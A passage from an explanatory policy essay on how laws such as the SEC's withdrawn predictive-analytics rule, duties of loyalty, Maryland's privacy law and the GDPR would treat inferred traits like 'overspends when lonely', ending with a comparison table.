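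Opponents objected mainly to the proposal's breadth. The Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group quoted in 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*, said the proposal would have imposed broad and prescriptive burdens on firms' use of technology. Critics also pointed out that its definition could cover a simple spreadsheet, and that firms might drop useful tools, such as reminders to save for retirement, to avoid checking each one for conflicts. Two of the five commissioners voted against the proposal, partly because it abandoned disclosure, the usual remedy in American securities law.

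The SEC withdrew its 2023 proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others, after a change of administration. It did not publish a judgement on the argument about steering, and said on its page for the rule only that it did not intend to finalise the proposals and would issue a new one if it returned to the subject. Asked about the mass withdrawal, it said it was "getting back to" its roots, according to a law firm's post, *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*.

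The objection that the rule was too broad was a good one, but a narrower rule could have met it by covering only prompts to trade that a firm personalises or times using data about the customer. That narrower rule would not have covered spreadsheets.

### Duties of loyalty and limits on use

A duty of loyalty is a legal obligation to act in someone's interests and not put one's own first. Lawyers and investment advisers owe it to their clients. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some companies holding sensitive personal data should owe similar duties to their users. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). US senators have introduced bills to create such duties since 2018, but Congress has not passed one.

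A duty of loyalty is attractive for behavioural models because it does not depend on the type of data or on what the user accepted. An app could keep "overspends when lonely" and use it to offer Denise a card lock, but not to time a loan offer. Nobody would have to decide whether loneliness is a health condition. The duty would also cover conclusions that neither the company nor Denise could foresee when she signed up, which consent covers poorly.

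Britain has a similar rule in finance. Since July 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has required firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial goals, with attention to those who are vulnerable. It is not a full duty of loyalty, because firms may still put their own profits first in some respects. It also covers only firms that the FCA regulates, so it does not apply to a mood-tracking app.

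Lina Khan and David Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), doubted that a duty of loyalty to users could work for companies that depend on advertising. Directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and a firm that earns more when users stay online cannot easily put the users first. A weak duty might do little except make the company look trustworthy. The duty is also vague. If Denise's app promotes a paid plan that does cut late-night spending, a court would have to decide, probably years later, whether the company was serving her or itself.

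The alternative is to ban specific practices even if the user consents to them. Maryland's privacy law, which took effect in October 2025, forbids companies to sell sensitive data even with consent, and lets them collect it only if it is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. It is easier to check whether a company obeys such a ban than whether it is loyal to its users. But Maryland's ban, like most, covers only listed types of sensitive data, so "overspends when lonely" could again fall outside it. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by defining bans by how data is used, for example by forbidding companies to time offers of credit, gambling or trading by a customer's recorded mood.

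One argument against stricter rules is their cost. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store left after the GDPR took effect, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. The study did not estimate the value of the privacy that people gained, and the GDPR is much broader than a ban on a few uses of data. Still, the finding suggests that compliance costs can reduce choice, and small developers are usually least able to bear them. The cost figure in the dispute over bank data is less relevant. The CFPB accepted that banks would spend up to $47 million a year, but the banks mostly objected to the expense of building systems to share data, not to the limits on using it.

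People could also lose services they value. Some budgeting apps are free because they earn commission on the loans and cards they recommend, and a ban on cross-selling might force them to charge people who are short of money. A badly drafted rule that prohibited inferring distress, rather than exploiting it, could do more harm by blocking the timed messages that help smokers quit and the checks for gamblers in trouble.

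The third objection is that Denise is an adult who can choose for herself. She may like getting a discount on a bad night or think a free app is worth some adverts. This is a strong argument against stopping her from sharing her data, but a weaker one against banning mood-timed offers, because few users know such timing is possible and hardly anyone asks for it. Under a ban, she could still buy the same things or take out the same loan at any hour she liked.

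A narrow ban would therefore take little away from users and be simpler to enforce than a general duty of loyalty, but it would also miss a great deal. A company could time its offers to the hour when Denise usually shops without ever recording her mood, and the therapy simulation showed how easily software finds such substitutes. A duty of loyalty would cover that case because it isn't limited to particular signals.

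### The two records under each law

The table covers a case in which Denise chose the apps herself, a wellness app holds the note about panic attacks, and a budgeting app worked out the trait from her moods and bank data.

| Law | What triggers it | "Journals about panic attacks" | "Overspends when lonely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Holder | Not covered | Not covered |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | Holder | Not covered | Probably covered, but with weak limits |
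| Health Breach Notification Rule | Holder and data | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Data | Covered | Probably exempt as financial data |
| Utah's chatbot law | Holder and use | Covered only if the app is a therapy-style chatbot | Not covered |
| CFPB bank data rule | Source of data and use | Not covered | Limits use, but the CFPB cannot enforce it |
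| GDPR (EU and UK) | Data | Special category data | Personal data, possibly special category |
| EU AI Act bans | Use | Covers harmful manipulation or exploitation by AI | The same, but loneliness alone is not a listed vulnerability |
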